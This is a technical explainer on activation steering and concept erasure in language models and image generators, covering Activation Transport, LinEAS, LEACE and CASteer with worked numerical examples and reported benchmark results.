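# Why concept-level control transfers across language and image generators

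## What are a language model, an image generator and an activation intervention?

Activation steering controls a generative AI model by changing the numbers it computes on the way to an output. The prompt and the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) stay the same. On a language model, steering can make the sentences more formal or less toxic. On an image generator, it can turn a photographic scene into a watercolour or keep blood out of a street scene. Researchers have mostly studied the two cases separately, as Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) note in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*. Yet some of the same methods work on both, even though a language model writes words in sequence and most image generators clean up random noise.

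### Writing one token at a time

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Given "a cat on a", it might put 20% on "mat", 3% on "laptop" and tiny amounts on tens of thousands of others. A sampling program picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. This is autoregressive generation. The probability of a whole text is then the product of all the single predictions:

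$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Token 40 depends on tokens 1 to 39 and never the other way round, so ordinary generation does not go back and revise.

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer has two steps. The attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into the current token's list, and the second step processes each list on its own. The list that a layer computes for one token is called an activation.

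### Turning noise into a picture

Diffusion models work on the whole image at once. Researchers define a process that gradually corrupts an image into noise, then train a network to run that process backwards (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025, *The Principles of Diffusion Models*). In the older method, the network learns to predict the noise added to a training image. Most leading systems now use flow matching, a closely related method, according to *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of design choices in image generators.

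The training rule for flow matching is short enough to give in full. *Z-Image* (2025), which describes a generator of that name, takes a training image $x_1$ and some random noise $x_0$ and mixes them in proportion $t$:

$$x_t = t\,x_1 + (1-t)\,x_0$$

The network sees the mixture and learns to predict the velocity, $x_1 - x_0$, which is the straight path from the noise to the image. When a user later asks for a new picture there is no $x_1$. The sampler starts from pure noise, asks the network for a velocity, moves a short way along it, and repeats:

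$$x_{\text{next}} = x + (t_{\text{next}} - t)\, v(x, t, \text{prompt})$$

(*Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) gives the same stepping rule with the clock running the other way.)

If a pixel's noise value is 0.2 and its final value should be 0.8, the velocity is 0.6, and four equal steps carry the pixel through 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65 to 0.8. The network needs more than one step because it can't predict that velocity exactly from pure noise. Many pictures are compatible with the same noise, so its prediction points towards their average. That average is blurry at first and sharpens with each step, so the coarse layout appears before the fine detail. A distilled model, which engineers have trained further to need fewer steps, may take only four.

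Some image generators do not use diffusion. A unified multimodal model converts images into discrete tokens, puts them in the same sequence as text tokens, and predicts both with the same weights and the product formula above.

### The route of one prompt

When a user types "a cat on a laptop" into a diffusion or flow model, a language network called the text encoder processes the prompt first and outputs a vector for each token. Early systems such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 mainly used an encoder called CLIP, later ones adopted T5, and the newest often use a complete language model or one that also accepts images.

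OpenAI trained CLIP's text encoder jointly with an image encoder, so that a caption and its picture get similar vectors, whereas Google trained T5 on text alone, as *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) explains. In the versions that *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) compared, the encoder of T5-XXL has about 4.7 billion parameters and CLIP has 354 million. FLUX.1 uses both CLIP and T5-XXL. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen2.5-VL as the encoder for Qwen-Image and Qwen3 as the encoder for Z-Image. Z-Image uses the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 and kept its weights frozen while the image part learned, so the network that processes the prompt is an ordinary language model that could also write text. Later image generators also use language models as encoders. Black Forest Labs (2025) built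 FLUX.2 around a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model from Mistral, and Qwen-Image-2.0 uses Qwen3-VL, according to *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Zhao, 2026).

The denoiser then turns noise into an image. It usually works on a compressed version of the picture, which a separate decoder expands into pixels at the end. Older systems use a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image grid and enlarges it again, while newer ones use a transformer, which handles the image as a sequence of patches. The denoiser runs once per step and receives the prompt vectors for "a cat on a laptop" each time.

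The prompt vectors enter the denoiser in one of two ways. With cross-attention, a layer scores each image position against every prompt vector and adds a mixture of the prompt vectors, weighted by those scores, to the numbers at that position. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes this as the step that guides denoising towards the text. For example, a patch where a keyboard is forming can draw mostly on the vector for "laptop". With joint attention, the denoiser puts the text tokens and image patches in one sequence and applies attention to all of it. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes how Qwen-Image keeps separate weights for text and image tokens and joins the two only in the attention step. Z-Image uses the same weights for both in its main stack. The prompt vectors normally stay unchanged under cross-attention,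 but under joint attention they change from layer to layer along with the image, so such a generator also has text activations inside the denoiser.

That gives several places to intervene:

1. In the text encoder. Poppi and colleagues add a vector to the encoder's final output for every token and leave the denoiser alone. The encoder needs to run only once, so one change there affects every denoising step.
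2. On the text tokens inside the denoiser, where the design has joint attention.
3. On the image positions inside the denoiser, at some or all layers. The change has to happen again at each step, and one may choose to make it at only some of them.

In a language model, the corresponding choice is which layers to alter and at which tokens. Rewriting the prompt, retraining the weights and filtering finished images are not activation interventions. Neither is guidance, a common technique in diffusion models that adds a term to the predicted velocity. Guidance changes the denoiser's output but not its internal activations.

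### Computing a steering vector

Z-Image's denoiser has 30 layers, and each activation in its main stack is a list of 3,840 numbers. Every token and every patch has one such list at each layer and each step. Comparing two inputs requires something smaller, so researchers usually pool the lists at one layer into a single list per input.

Some researchers pool activations differently for text and images. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues wrote sentence pairs that differed in the final word, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and took the last token's activation. For images, they averaged over all image tokens. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, averaged for both and found this more robust than using the last token. Averaging discards information about location. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026),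 who steer image generators away from unsafe content, list this as a limitation of their method, since a small unsafe detail in one corner may barely change the average.

Once each input has a single list, the simplest steering vector takes a few lines of arithmetic. Imagine a network whose activations contain just two numbers, and four pooled activations from it:

| | Kitchen | Carpet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
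| Dirty | (4, 1) | (6, 3) | (5, 2) |
| Clean | (1, 2) | (3, 0) | (2, 1) |

The difference of means is (5, 2) − (2, 1) = (3, 1). To make a new scene dirtier, add this vector to its activations while the model generates. A clean car at (2, 2) moves to (5, 3). In general

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $h$ is the activation, $v$ the steering vector and $\alpha$ the steering strength. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the car stops halfway, at (3.5, 2.5), and a negative $\alpha$ makes things cleaner. In a real generator the program adds the same vector at each chosen token or patch. The scale of $\alpha$ has no common unit, because some researchers first shrink or stretch $v$ to length one and others leave it as it came.

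### Three strengths of "concepts are directions"

Adding the same vector to every input makes sense only if the concept has a simple layout in activation space. The linear representation hypothesis is that it does. People use the name for several claims of different strength, and *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) separates them.

The weakest is linear separability, which means that a flat boundary divides the activations with the concept from those without it. The boundary is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and the equivalent of a plane in 3,840. The toy data pass this test because the first number is above 3.5 for everything dirty and below 3.5 for everything clean. But soiling the kitchen moves its activation by (3, −1), while soiling the carpet moves its activation by (3, 3). The steering vector (3, 1) is the average of these two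 different directions. Adding it to the clean kitchen gives (4, 3), whereas the real dirty kitchen is at (4, 1). A classifier would label the steered kitchen dirty because it has crossed the boundary, but its second number is too high by two. If that number tracked brightness, the steered picture would be dirtier but also too bright.

A stronger claim is that the concept has one consistent direction. For any two inputs that differ only in cleanliness, the change in activation is a multiple of the same vector $v$, though the multiple may vary. Suppose the kitchen's activation moves from (1, 2) to (4, 3) and the carpet's from (3, 0) to (9, 2). The changes are (3, 1) and (6, 2), which point the same way. Steering by (3, 1) then moves the kitchen's activation all the way to its target but the carpet's only halfway, so we still need to find a suitable strength for each input.

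The strongest claim is additivity, which means that the change is always the same vector, in both length and direction. If it holds, the same strength works for every input, and concepts can be combined by adding their vectors. For example, adding the vectors for "dirty" and "old" turns a clean new kitchen into a dirty old one.

A successful linear classifier establishes only the first of these, while steering with a difference of means assumes something close to the second. A method can also work without the full claim being true if its users tolerate some side effects, or if the concept behaves as claimed over the range of inputs they care about.

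### Three claims in the word "transfer"

A claim that concept control "transfers" from text to images may be about the method, the direction or the safety evidence. Each kind of claim needs different experiments, and the following sections discuss the three in turn.

Transfer of the method means that the same procedure works in a second model after being refitted to that model. Rodríguez and colleagues showed this with Activation Transport, which learns a simple adjustment for each number in an activation. They fitted it to toxic and non-toxic sentences in the language model Gemma2-2B, and the share of toxic continuations fell from 4.17% to 0.56%. They then refitted it to Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator with a U-Net, using prompts with and without a style such as cyberpunk. The share of images showing the desired style rose from about 12% to about 95%. They did not move any vector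 from one model to the other, so the result would hold even if the two networks stored concepts in unrelated ways.

A stronger claim is that the direction itself transfers, so that a vector found in one modality or model can steer another. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues computed vectors from sentence pairs alone and added them, unchanged, to the image tokens of UniAR, a unified multimodal model. At its middle layers, these text vectors recovered on average 84% of the steering effect of vectors computed from images. Direct addition is possible because UniAR generates text and images with shared weights. Activations in two separate models usually differ in length, or at least in coordinates, so researchers must first fit a mapping between them. Poppi and colleagues fitted such a mapping on harmless text and used it to transfer a safety direction from the language model Llama 3.1 to the T5-XXL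 encoder of FLUX.1 Schnell. The attack success rate, the share of outputs from unsafe prompts that a classifier labels unsafe, fell from 30.7% to 3.8%.

Evidence transfers between modalities if a test result in one is a good guide to what would happen in the other. On Gemma2-2B, Activation Transport cut toxicity by a factor of 7.5 and lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, only from 53.1 to 51.3. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tried the same form of Activation Transport on Z-Image, at a quarter of full strength and with a gate meant to spare harmless prompts. The attack success rate dropped from 33.91% to 2.61%, much as the text result would suggest. But the CLIP score, an automatic measure of how well an image matches its text, fell from 0.35 to 0.22 on ordinary captions. A plain difference of means on the same model left it at 0.34. MMLU and CLIP scores are in different units,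 so comparing them is rough, but the damage was visible in the images. When asked for a spiderweb tattoo with a swastika at its centre, the steered model produced an abstract shape with no recognisable tattoo.

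## How does one method steer both a language model and an image generator?

Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple published Activation Transport, the source of several examples above, in late 2024 and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They say no earlier activation method had worked on both language models and diffusion models. Researchers could already steer diffusion models without retraining them, but mostly by altering the diffusion procedure itself, which language models don't have.

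Simple steering adds the same vector to every activation. This can push the network's internal numbers to values that never occurred in training, which may ruin the output. Activation Transport was designed to avoid this by trying to get both the average and the spread of those numbers right. The name refers to optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about turning one distribution into another with as little total movement as possible.

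### Fitting a line to each neuron

Suppose we want a language model to write about football. Rodríguez and colleagues collected 700 sentences that contain this concept (the target) and 700 sentences about other things (the source). They ran all of them through the model and averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens. The method then works on each position in the resulting list of averages separately. Researchers often call such a position a neuron.

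For a single neuron, optimal transport has an exact answer. The cheapest map keeps the values in order, so the lowest source value goes to the lowest target value, the median goes to the median, and so on:

$$T^\star(a) = Q_{\text{target}}\big(F_{\text{source}}(a)\big)$$

Here $F_{\text{source}}(a)$ is the share of source values at or below $a$, and $Q_{\text{target}}$ turns that share back into a target value. Estimating and storing two such curves for every neuron in a large network would be unwieldy. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore replace them with an affine map, which multiplies by one number and adds another:

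$$T(a) = \omega a + \beta$$

To fit it, they sort the source values and the target values from low to high, pair them by rank, and find the line that comes closest to all the pairs. With $m_a$ and $m_b$ for the two means, and $a_{(i)}$ and $b_{(i)}$ for the $i$-th smallest values, least squares gives

$$\omega = \frac{\sum_i (a_{(i)} - m_a)(b_{(i)} - m_b)}{\sum_i (a_{(i)} - m_a)^2}, \qquad \beta = m_b - \omega m_a$$

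Suppose one neuron has the values 1, 2 and 3 on the ordinary (source) sentences and 4, 6 and 8 on the football (target) sentences. The means are 2 and 6. The source values differ from their mean by −1, 0 and 1, and the target values differ from theirs by −2, 0 and 2. The top of the fraction is then 4 and the bottom is 2, so the slope is 2 and the offset is 6 − 2 × 2 = 2.

(The preprint has a misprint in this formula. It divides by the target's squared deviations, which would give a slope of 4/8 = 0.5 and squeeze the values together when they ought to spread out. The ICLR version has the correct denominator.)

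The steering strength $\lambda$ sets how far each value travels along the way from its old position to its new one:

$$T(a, \lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\, T(a)$$

| Source value | Half strength | Full strength | Mean shift | Target value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

The mean-shift column shows the result of adding the difference of means, 6 − 2 = 4, to every value. This matches the average but not the extremes, because it can't change the spread. Rodríguez and colleagues call this special case, where the slope is 1, Mean-AcT, and they call the full line Linear-AcT. In Gemma2-2B, they found that many neurons varied by different amounts on toxic and non-toxic sentences, so the slope matters in a real model.

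Pairing by rank compares two whole sets of sentences, so a toxic sentence doesn't need a polite counterpart. But the line will also pick up any incidental difference between the sets. If all the football sentences were in the past tense, the steered model would probably drift into the past tense too.

Older methods compute $a + \lambda v$, with no set point at which to stop increasing $\lambda$. Activation Transport gives $\lambda$ a fixed scale, where a value of 1 means that the activations have reached the target. The theory predicts the strongest effect at $\lambda = 1$, which can be tested on both text and images.

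### From one neuron to the whole network

Steering one layer changes the input to the next, so a line fitted for layer 2 on unsteered activations will be slightly wrong once layer 1 is steered. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore fit the layers in order. They fit the first layer, run the sentences again with that layer steered, fit the second layer on the resulting activations, and repeat this for the remaining layers. The gain was small in their comparison. On Gemma2-2B, 0.65% of continuations were toxic when they fitted all layers at once and 0.56% when they fitted them in order, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

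The choice between averaging activations over all tokens and using only the last token's mattered more. Using only the last token cut toxicity to 0.47%, compared with 0.70% for averaging, but it also lowered the score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, from 53.1 to 48.5. With averaging, the score was 51.9.

A few hundred sentences give little information about extreme values, so when removing a concept, the method changes only values within the range of the source data. In the example above, that range is 1 to 3, so a value of 10 stays at 10, although the line would map it to 22. Without this limit, Gemma2-2B became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text. When adding a concept, Rodríguez and colleagues drop the limit and change every value.

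The method needs little memory and computation. It stores two numbers per neuron, or 0.91 megabytes for the steered layers in Gemma2-2B, and the range limit doubles that. If the user fixes the strength in advance and steers right after a linear layer, they can fold the multiplication and addition into that layer's weights, so the steered model runs exactly as fast as before.

The method is simple because it gives each neuron its own line without regard to the others. These lines can stretch and shift the distribution, but they cannot change how strongly two neurons are correlated. Later methods based on covariances try to correct this limitation.

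The procedure needs two sets of inputs, a network that produces lists of numbers, and a way to change those numbers while the network is running. None of these requirements is specific to words, so the same method can steer both a language model and an image generator.

### Toxicity, concepts and truthfulness in text

For the toxicity test, Rodríguez and colleagues gave each model 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic language and used a classifier to judge the continuations. By this measure, the toxic share fell by a factor of 7.5 on Gemma2-2B and 4.3 on Llama3-8B (from 5.80% to 1.35%), while Llama3-8B's MMLU score went from 65.3 to 64.5. They also used the chat version of Llama3-8B as a second judge. It too found less toxicity on both models, but the reductions were smaller, from 13.4% to 4.1% on Gemma2-2B and from 15.0% to 6.7% on Llama3-8B, or factors of roughly 3 and 2.

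Mean-AcT, the plain mean shift, did just as well as Linear-AcT in this test. It left 0.54% of Gemma2-2B's continuations toxic, compared with 0.56% for Linear-AcT. On Llama3-8B, the figures were 1.38% and 1.35%. The slope therefore had no measurable benefit for reducing toxicity, and a difference of means in the right layers was enough.

The slope proved useful when the aim was to add a concept. The researchers chose seven concepts, including football, clouds and churches, and had Gemma2-2B continue the words "Once upon a time" at different strengths. Without steering, the model wrote about an old man who lives in a forest and collects mushrooms. At half strength for football, it wrote about a woman called Sarah who plays soccer on Saturday mornings. At full strength, the fairy tale was replaced by a history of football on television. Across all seven concepts, Linear-AcT had its strongest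 effect near $\lambda = 1$, as the theory predicts, with the concept appearing in a median of 87% of sentences. At higher strengths, the text got worse and the concept appeared less often. Mean-AcT peaked at a strength of about 2.5, where the scale no longer has its intended meaning.

Truthfulness is a less obvious candidate for a concept. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and in one version the model has to give the highest probability to the single correct answer. Linear-AcT raised the share of correct choices from 21.05% to 26.00% on Gemma2-2B and from 25.46% to 33.22% on Llama3-8B, while their MMLU scores fell by 1.6 and 0.6 points. The researchers call these gains a "4.9x and 7.5x increase" in their summary on Apple's website, but the table beneath shows that they are percentage points. The relative increases were about a quarter and a third, and both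 models still chose wrong answers most of the time.

### Styles and pink elephants

For images, Rodríguez and colleagues used a version of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), whose denoiser is a U-Net, and FLUX.1-schnell, whose denoiser is a transformer. Both were distilled models that take only four steps per image.

The method learned each style from 2,048 ordinary captions, used as the source, and the same captions with added phrases, used as the target. The phrases for watercolour include "wet-on-wet application" and "soft blending". Those for cyberpunk include neon signs, androids and rain-soaked streets, so this "style" also adds a good deal of content. The lines were fitted on the denoiser's activations, and the method was then tested by generating images for 512 new captions with no style words. A CLIP-based classifier counted the style as present if the image was closer to "a picture of"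 that style than to "a picture of something".

This test produced the rise to about 95% on SDXL, and the images kept roughly 80% of their measured similarity to the original caption. Full strength produced the most style on both SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell, and the most football content on Gemma2-2B. I think this would be a striking coincidence if the scale were arbitrary.

Results were less consistent across individual images than the averages indicate. On SDXL, Mean-AcT failed to produce art nouveau for several prompts and impressionism for a fire truck in a city street, while Linear-AcT produced both styles for the same prompts. The slope therefore seems to matter more for styles than it did for toxicity, although the evidence is only a handful of published examples. On FLUX.1-schnell, even Linear-AcT made a black cat in a bathroom sink only faintly sketch-like. The classifier's scores also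 call for some caution. It found the style in 12% of unsteered images, many of which are probably false positives, and it isn't fully independent of SDXL, which also uses CLIP to encode prompts.

The second image task was to leave something out, which image generators do badly. When SDXL is prompted for a plate of food with a pink elephant missing, it draws the elephant. Its negative prompt, a separate field for unwanted things, did not reliably help. Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that the text encoder may treat a sentence as a bag of words, so that "elephant" affects the image much more than "missing" does.

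The source captions mention a pink elephant, and the target captions are the same ones without it. The tests used 512 captions with phrases such as "without a pink elephant", and were repeated for a gorilla and a white bear. In an SDXL image of a plate of food, the elephant faded as the steering strength rose from 0 to 1 and was gone at 1, while the food remained. Some other images changed in unintended ways at full strength. FLUX.1-schnell was harder to steer, and the white bear still appeared at full strength in several of the published examples.

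The prompt said there should be no elephant, so the steering helped the model do what the user wanted. This is a milder test than removing something the user requested, which a safety method has to do.

### What the researchers changed for images

Apple's website says that the method works on both kinds of model "without any modification". That is true of the formula. The sorting, the line, the fitting in layer order and the scale from 0 to 1 are the same in both. Several choices around the formula are different:

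- On images, the researchers averaged activations over positions in the picture instead of tokens, then applied the resulting map to every position separately.
- In the language models, the best layers depended on the model and the task. In SDXL they steered all the normalisation layers of the U-Net, which rescale activations to a standard range. In FLUX.1-schnell they steered the outputs of whole blocks, and left out the last ones because steering close to the output spoiled the images.
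- Of the two text encoders in FLUX.1-schnell, they relied on T5-XXL alone, to bring in the effects of language modelling.
- For text they used separate collections of sentences. For images they used the same captions with and without extra phrases, which makes for a cleaner contrast.
- They measured damage to text with MMLU and with predictions of Wikipedia text, and damage to images with CLIP similarity to the caption.

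None of this is unusual, since a user who moved from one language model to another would also have to choose layers again. But optimal transport theory did not predict which FLUX blocks to leave alone, so someone had to identify them by looking at spoiled images.

### The methods that did not carry over

Rodríguez and colleagues compared their method with three older ones from work on language models. ActAdd subtracts the activations of one prompt from those of a contrasting prompt and adds the difference to the model's activations. ITI-C trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart and pushes activations at right angles to the boundary it finds. AURA reduces each neuron's activation, with larger reductions for neurons that are individually better at distinguishing toxic from non-toxic sentences.

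| Method | What it does to a neuron's value | Toxic text, Gemma2-2B | Toxic text, Llama3-8B | On image generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | Nothing | 4.17% | 5.80% | |
| ActAdd | Adds a constant from one pair of prompts | 3.96% | 5.57% | Judged inapplicable |
| AURA | Multiplies by a number between 0 and 1 | 2.12% | 1.90% | Noisy images |
| ITI-C | Adds a constant from a classifier | 0.74% | 1.60% | Adds styles, poor at removal |
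| Mean-AcT | Adds the difference of means | 0.54% | 1.38% | Adds most styles, removes concepts |
| Linear-AcT | Multiplies and adds | 0.56% | 1.35% | Adds styles, removes most concepts |

The researchers left ActAdd out of the image tests, saying only that it is not applicable to images. This is probably because it uses the activation at the last token, and an image has no useful last token. Averaging over positions would avoid this problem, but the result would be close to Mean-AcT. ActAdd also had hardly any effect on toxicity in text, so we learn little about images from its absence.

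AURA cut toxicity by about half in Gemma2-2B and by two thirds in Llama3-8B, but produced noise on images. The study does not explain why, but a possible reason is how AURA treats a neuron that perfectly separates the examples with the concept from those without it. AURA multiplies that neuron's output by 0. If the neuron had the values 4, 6 and 8 with the concept and 1, 2 and 3 without it, it would now always be at 0, a value it never has in either set. A language model apparently remains fluent despite this change in many neurons. A denoiser may not work under the same change, because it has to produce an exact velocity for every part of the picture and has no step that rounds off its errors, as choosing a token does in a language model.

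ITI-C needed adapting for image generators, so the researchers trained its classifier on activations averaged over the picture and applied the shift at each position. It could then add styles to both generators' images, but it tended to exaggerate them and distort the rest of the scene. Its best strength was 2 on SDXL and 1 on FLUX.1-schnell, compared with 8 for toxicity in Gemma2-2B, 3 for toxicity in Llama3-8B and about 5 for adding concepts to text. One can find these values only by trial and error, which is tolerable on a benchmark but awkward for a user who wants to adjust a style slightly.

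According to the preprint, ITI-C failed at removing concepts because the strengths needed to remove an elephant also made the images lose their other content. At its best setting on SDXL, it left the gorilla in place in one set of examples and blurred the picture while removing the elephant. This verdict is a little too harsh for FLUX.1-schnell. In the preprint's examples for that model, ITI-C at strength 5 removes a white bear that Linear-AcT does not, though other parts of the scene change too.

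The constant shift alone does not explain why ITI-C failed to remove the concepts from SDXL, because Mean-AcT succeeded even though it cannot change the spread of a neuron's values either. ITI-C takes its direction from a classifier that best separates the two sets of activations, which may not be the direction an activation moves when the elephant disappears. Mean-AcT also sets the size of its shift from the data and leaves values outside the observed range unchanged. The experiments do not show which of these differences explains the result.

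All five methods in the table are affine maps, which lets Rodríguez and colleagues treat the older methods as special cases of their own. Being an affine map of activations is therefore not enough to make a method work on images. The two methods that worked on both tasks move activations to where the target activations actually are. This plausibly explains their success, but the inventors of those two methods ran the comparison and adapted ITI-C themselves.

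### Learning all the layers together

When the layers are fitted in order, each line is chosen for its own layer alone, even if it causes problems in later layers. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces LinEAS, which keeps the lines but adjusts the slopes and offsets of all layers at the same time. It does this by gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

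Gradient descent needs a single number to reduce. For each neuron, LinEAS sorts the steered source values $u$ and the target values $v$, and takes the average squared gap between values of the same rank:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(u_{(i)} - v_{(i)}\big)^2$$

It then adds up these gaps over all neurons and layers. In the earlier example, the unsteered values 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 4 and 5 away from the targets 4, 6 and 8, so the average squared gap is about 16.7. The mean shift reduces it to 0.67, and the full line reduces it to 0. Unlike in Activation Transport, fitting a line in layer 3 also takes into account the gaps that line causes in layer 20.

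The researchers tested this with only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, on four language models. These are the shares of toxic continuations, with each method in its best type of layer:

| Model | No steering | Linear-AcT | LinEAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 4.00% | 1.60% | 0.73% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 3.00% | 1.50% | 1.07% |
| Qwen-7B | 3.92% | 2.25% | 1.88% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 4.30% | 2.23% | 2.30% |

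LinEAS was ahead on three models and level on the fourth, and lost at most about one point on MMLU. When the researchers steered DeepSeek-7B at its normalisation layers, the layer type that worked best for Gemma2-2B, Linear-AcT raised toxicity from 4.30% to 5.62%, while LinEAS lowered it to 2.30%. So even among language models, a method that works on one can have the opposite of the intended effect on another.

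Much of LinEAS's advantage over Linear-AcT comes from the small number of example sentences. With 1,024 examples, Linear-AcT caught up on several models and did better at truthfulness, where it raised Qwen-7B from 37.8% to 42.6% correct, compared with 39.6% for LinEAS. With 32 examples, Linear-AcT made the same model worse than it was without steering and lowered Gemma2-2B's MMLU score to 27.6, close to guessing. LinEAS did neither. However, LinEAS takes longer to fit (564 seconds against 16 in the toxicity test) and has to send gradients back through the whole model, which Linear-AcT does not.

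Gradient descent also lets the researchers penalize each change, so that most neurons stay untouched. On Qwen-7B, restricting the steering to about 1% of the neurons preserved the reduction in toxicity and did less harm to the model's general abilities. Such sparse maps are also easier to combine. When the researchers applied the maps for two concepts, such as fishing and elephants, to Gemma2-2B together, both concepts appeared in 19% of the texts, compared with 1.3% for Linear-AcT and 17% when the prompt asked for both.

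The image experiments used DMD2, a diffusion model run with a single denoising step, with five styles fitted from 32 prompts each. CLIP similarity to the style was almost the same for LinEAS (0.30) and Linear-AcT (0.29), but ten people who compared the pictures clearly favored LinEAS. They were asked which image best combined prompt and style while staying faithful to the unsteered picture. Over 1,000 judgments, they preferred LinEAS in 63% of cases, Linear-AcT in 24% and ITI-C in 12%. Either the CLIP score misses most of what people care about here, or the participants were rewarding general image quality. In both cases, the CLIP score is a weak way to rank methods that are close together.

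DMD2 turns noise into an image in one step, so the experiment doesn't test whether the steering works in diffusion models that run the same network repeatedly. Using a single step also keeps the compute needed for training manageable, because gradients flow back through only one pass.

The *LinEAS* code, released by Rodriguez, Klein and colleagues, uses one program to collect activations, learn the maps and evaluate the steered model for both the language model Gemma2-2B and the image generator DMD2. The user sets the layer-name pattern, optimiser and learning rate separately for each model. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) builds on the same maps and adds a small classifier in each layer that sets the steering strength according to the input. When trained on the original objective alone, the classifier learned to steer everything at close to full strength, so the method also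 adds a penalty for moving activations away from their original values.

All of these models are now old and small. The language models have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, while FLUX.2's text encoder alone is three times as large as the biggest one. The image generators date from 2024 or earlier and ran in one or four steps. Activation Transport's success on SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell shows that one procedure can work in both modalities. But it has since done poorly on newer image models, so it is unclear how often this will happen.

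## What do these methods need to know about a model?

The simplest explanation of transfer is that methods like Activation Transport use only a few statistics of a model's activations, such as averages, which are calculated the same way whether the model generates text or images.

Concept erasure, which removes a concept from a model's activations, is a good test of this explanation because there is a proof of exactly what the edit achieves. Researchers have since applied the same formulas to language models and image generators.

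### Erasing a concept with the smallest edit

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Give each input a label of 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not. A number in the activation has zero covariance with the label if its average is the same in both groups. Listing the covariances for all the numbers in an activation gives a vector, and for a yes/no label this vector is a rescaled difference of means:

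$$c = p\,(1-p)\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Here $p$ is the share of inputs with the concept, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average activations with and without it. The covariance between the activations and the concept therefore points in the same direction as the simplest steering vector, $\mu_1 - \mu_0$.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that linear prediction of a concept fails exactly when this covariance is zero. A linear predictor multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results, so its average output for a group equals its output for the group's average activation. If both groups have the same average activation, the predictor gives them the same average output and can't do better than a constant guess, provided that we measure its errors with a convex loss, as the usual training methods for classifiers do. Conversely, if no linear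 predictor beats a constant guess, the group averages must be equal.

Replacing every activation with the same list of numbers would bring the covariance to zero, but it would also destroy everything else. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the affine map that reaches zero covariance with the smallest average squared change to the activations. It has an exact formula, so nobody has to train anything. For a single concept, the formula comes down to

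$$r(x) = x - k(x)\,c, \qquad k(x) = \frac{c^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{c^\top \Sigma^{-1} c}$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation and $\Sigma$ is the matrix of covariances between the activation's own numbers. The factor $k(x)$ measures how much of the concept an activation contains, after allowing for those covariances.

Take activations of two numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a covariance of 0.5 between them:

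$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad c = (1, 0)$$

(A yes/no label would require a shorter $c$ than (0.4, 0), but the result is the same because erasure depends only on the direction of $c$.) The formula for $k(x)$ then simplifies to the first number minus half the second. For the activation (0.8, 0.5), this is 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55. Subtracting 0.55 from the first number gives (0.25, 0.5).

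Plain projection, which removes everything along $c$, sends the same point to (0, 0.5). It also brings the covariance with the concept to zero, but its average squared change is 1, compared with 0.75 for LEACE. The two numbers are correlated, so a second number of 0.5 predicts a first number of 0.25 even if we know nothing about the concept. LEACE keeps that predictable part, while plain projection sets the first number to 0 for every input.

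The difference is larger in real networks. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the input to every layer of several language models. On LLaMA 7B, the error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with SAL, an older method based on plain projection. Erasing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69. The model evidently relied on part of speech, and plain projection also damaged other information.

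### Plain projection in an image generator

*CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) uses plain projection to keep unwanted concepts out of images. It works on the outputs of the cross-attention layers, where the image patches take in information from the prompt. To find the direction for a style, it generates images from pairs of prompts such as "A picture of a man, baroque style" and "A picture of a man". It then averages the cross-attention outputs over all patches and takes the difference of means between the two sets of prompts, separately for each layer and denoising step.

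With $s$ for this vector, scaled to length one, the edit to each patch is

$$h' = h - \beta\,(s \cdot h)\,s$$

The product $s \cdot h$ measures how much of the concept the patch contains, so a patch with none of it doesn't change. Adding a fixed vector would instead move every patch by the same amount. In one example from SDXL, the patches with high values for the cartoon dog Snoopy at the first denoising step were the ones that later formed Snoopy. With prompts for Pikachu or an ordinary dog, the values were low everywhere.

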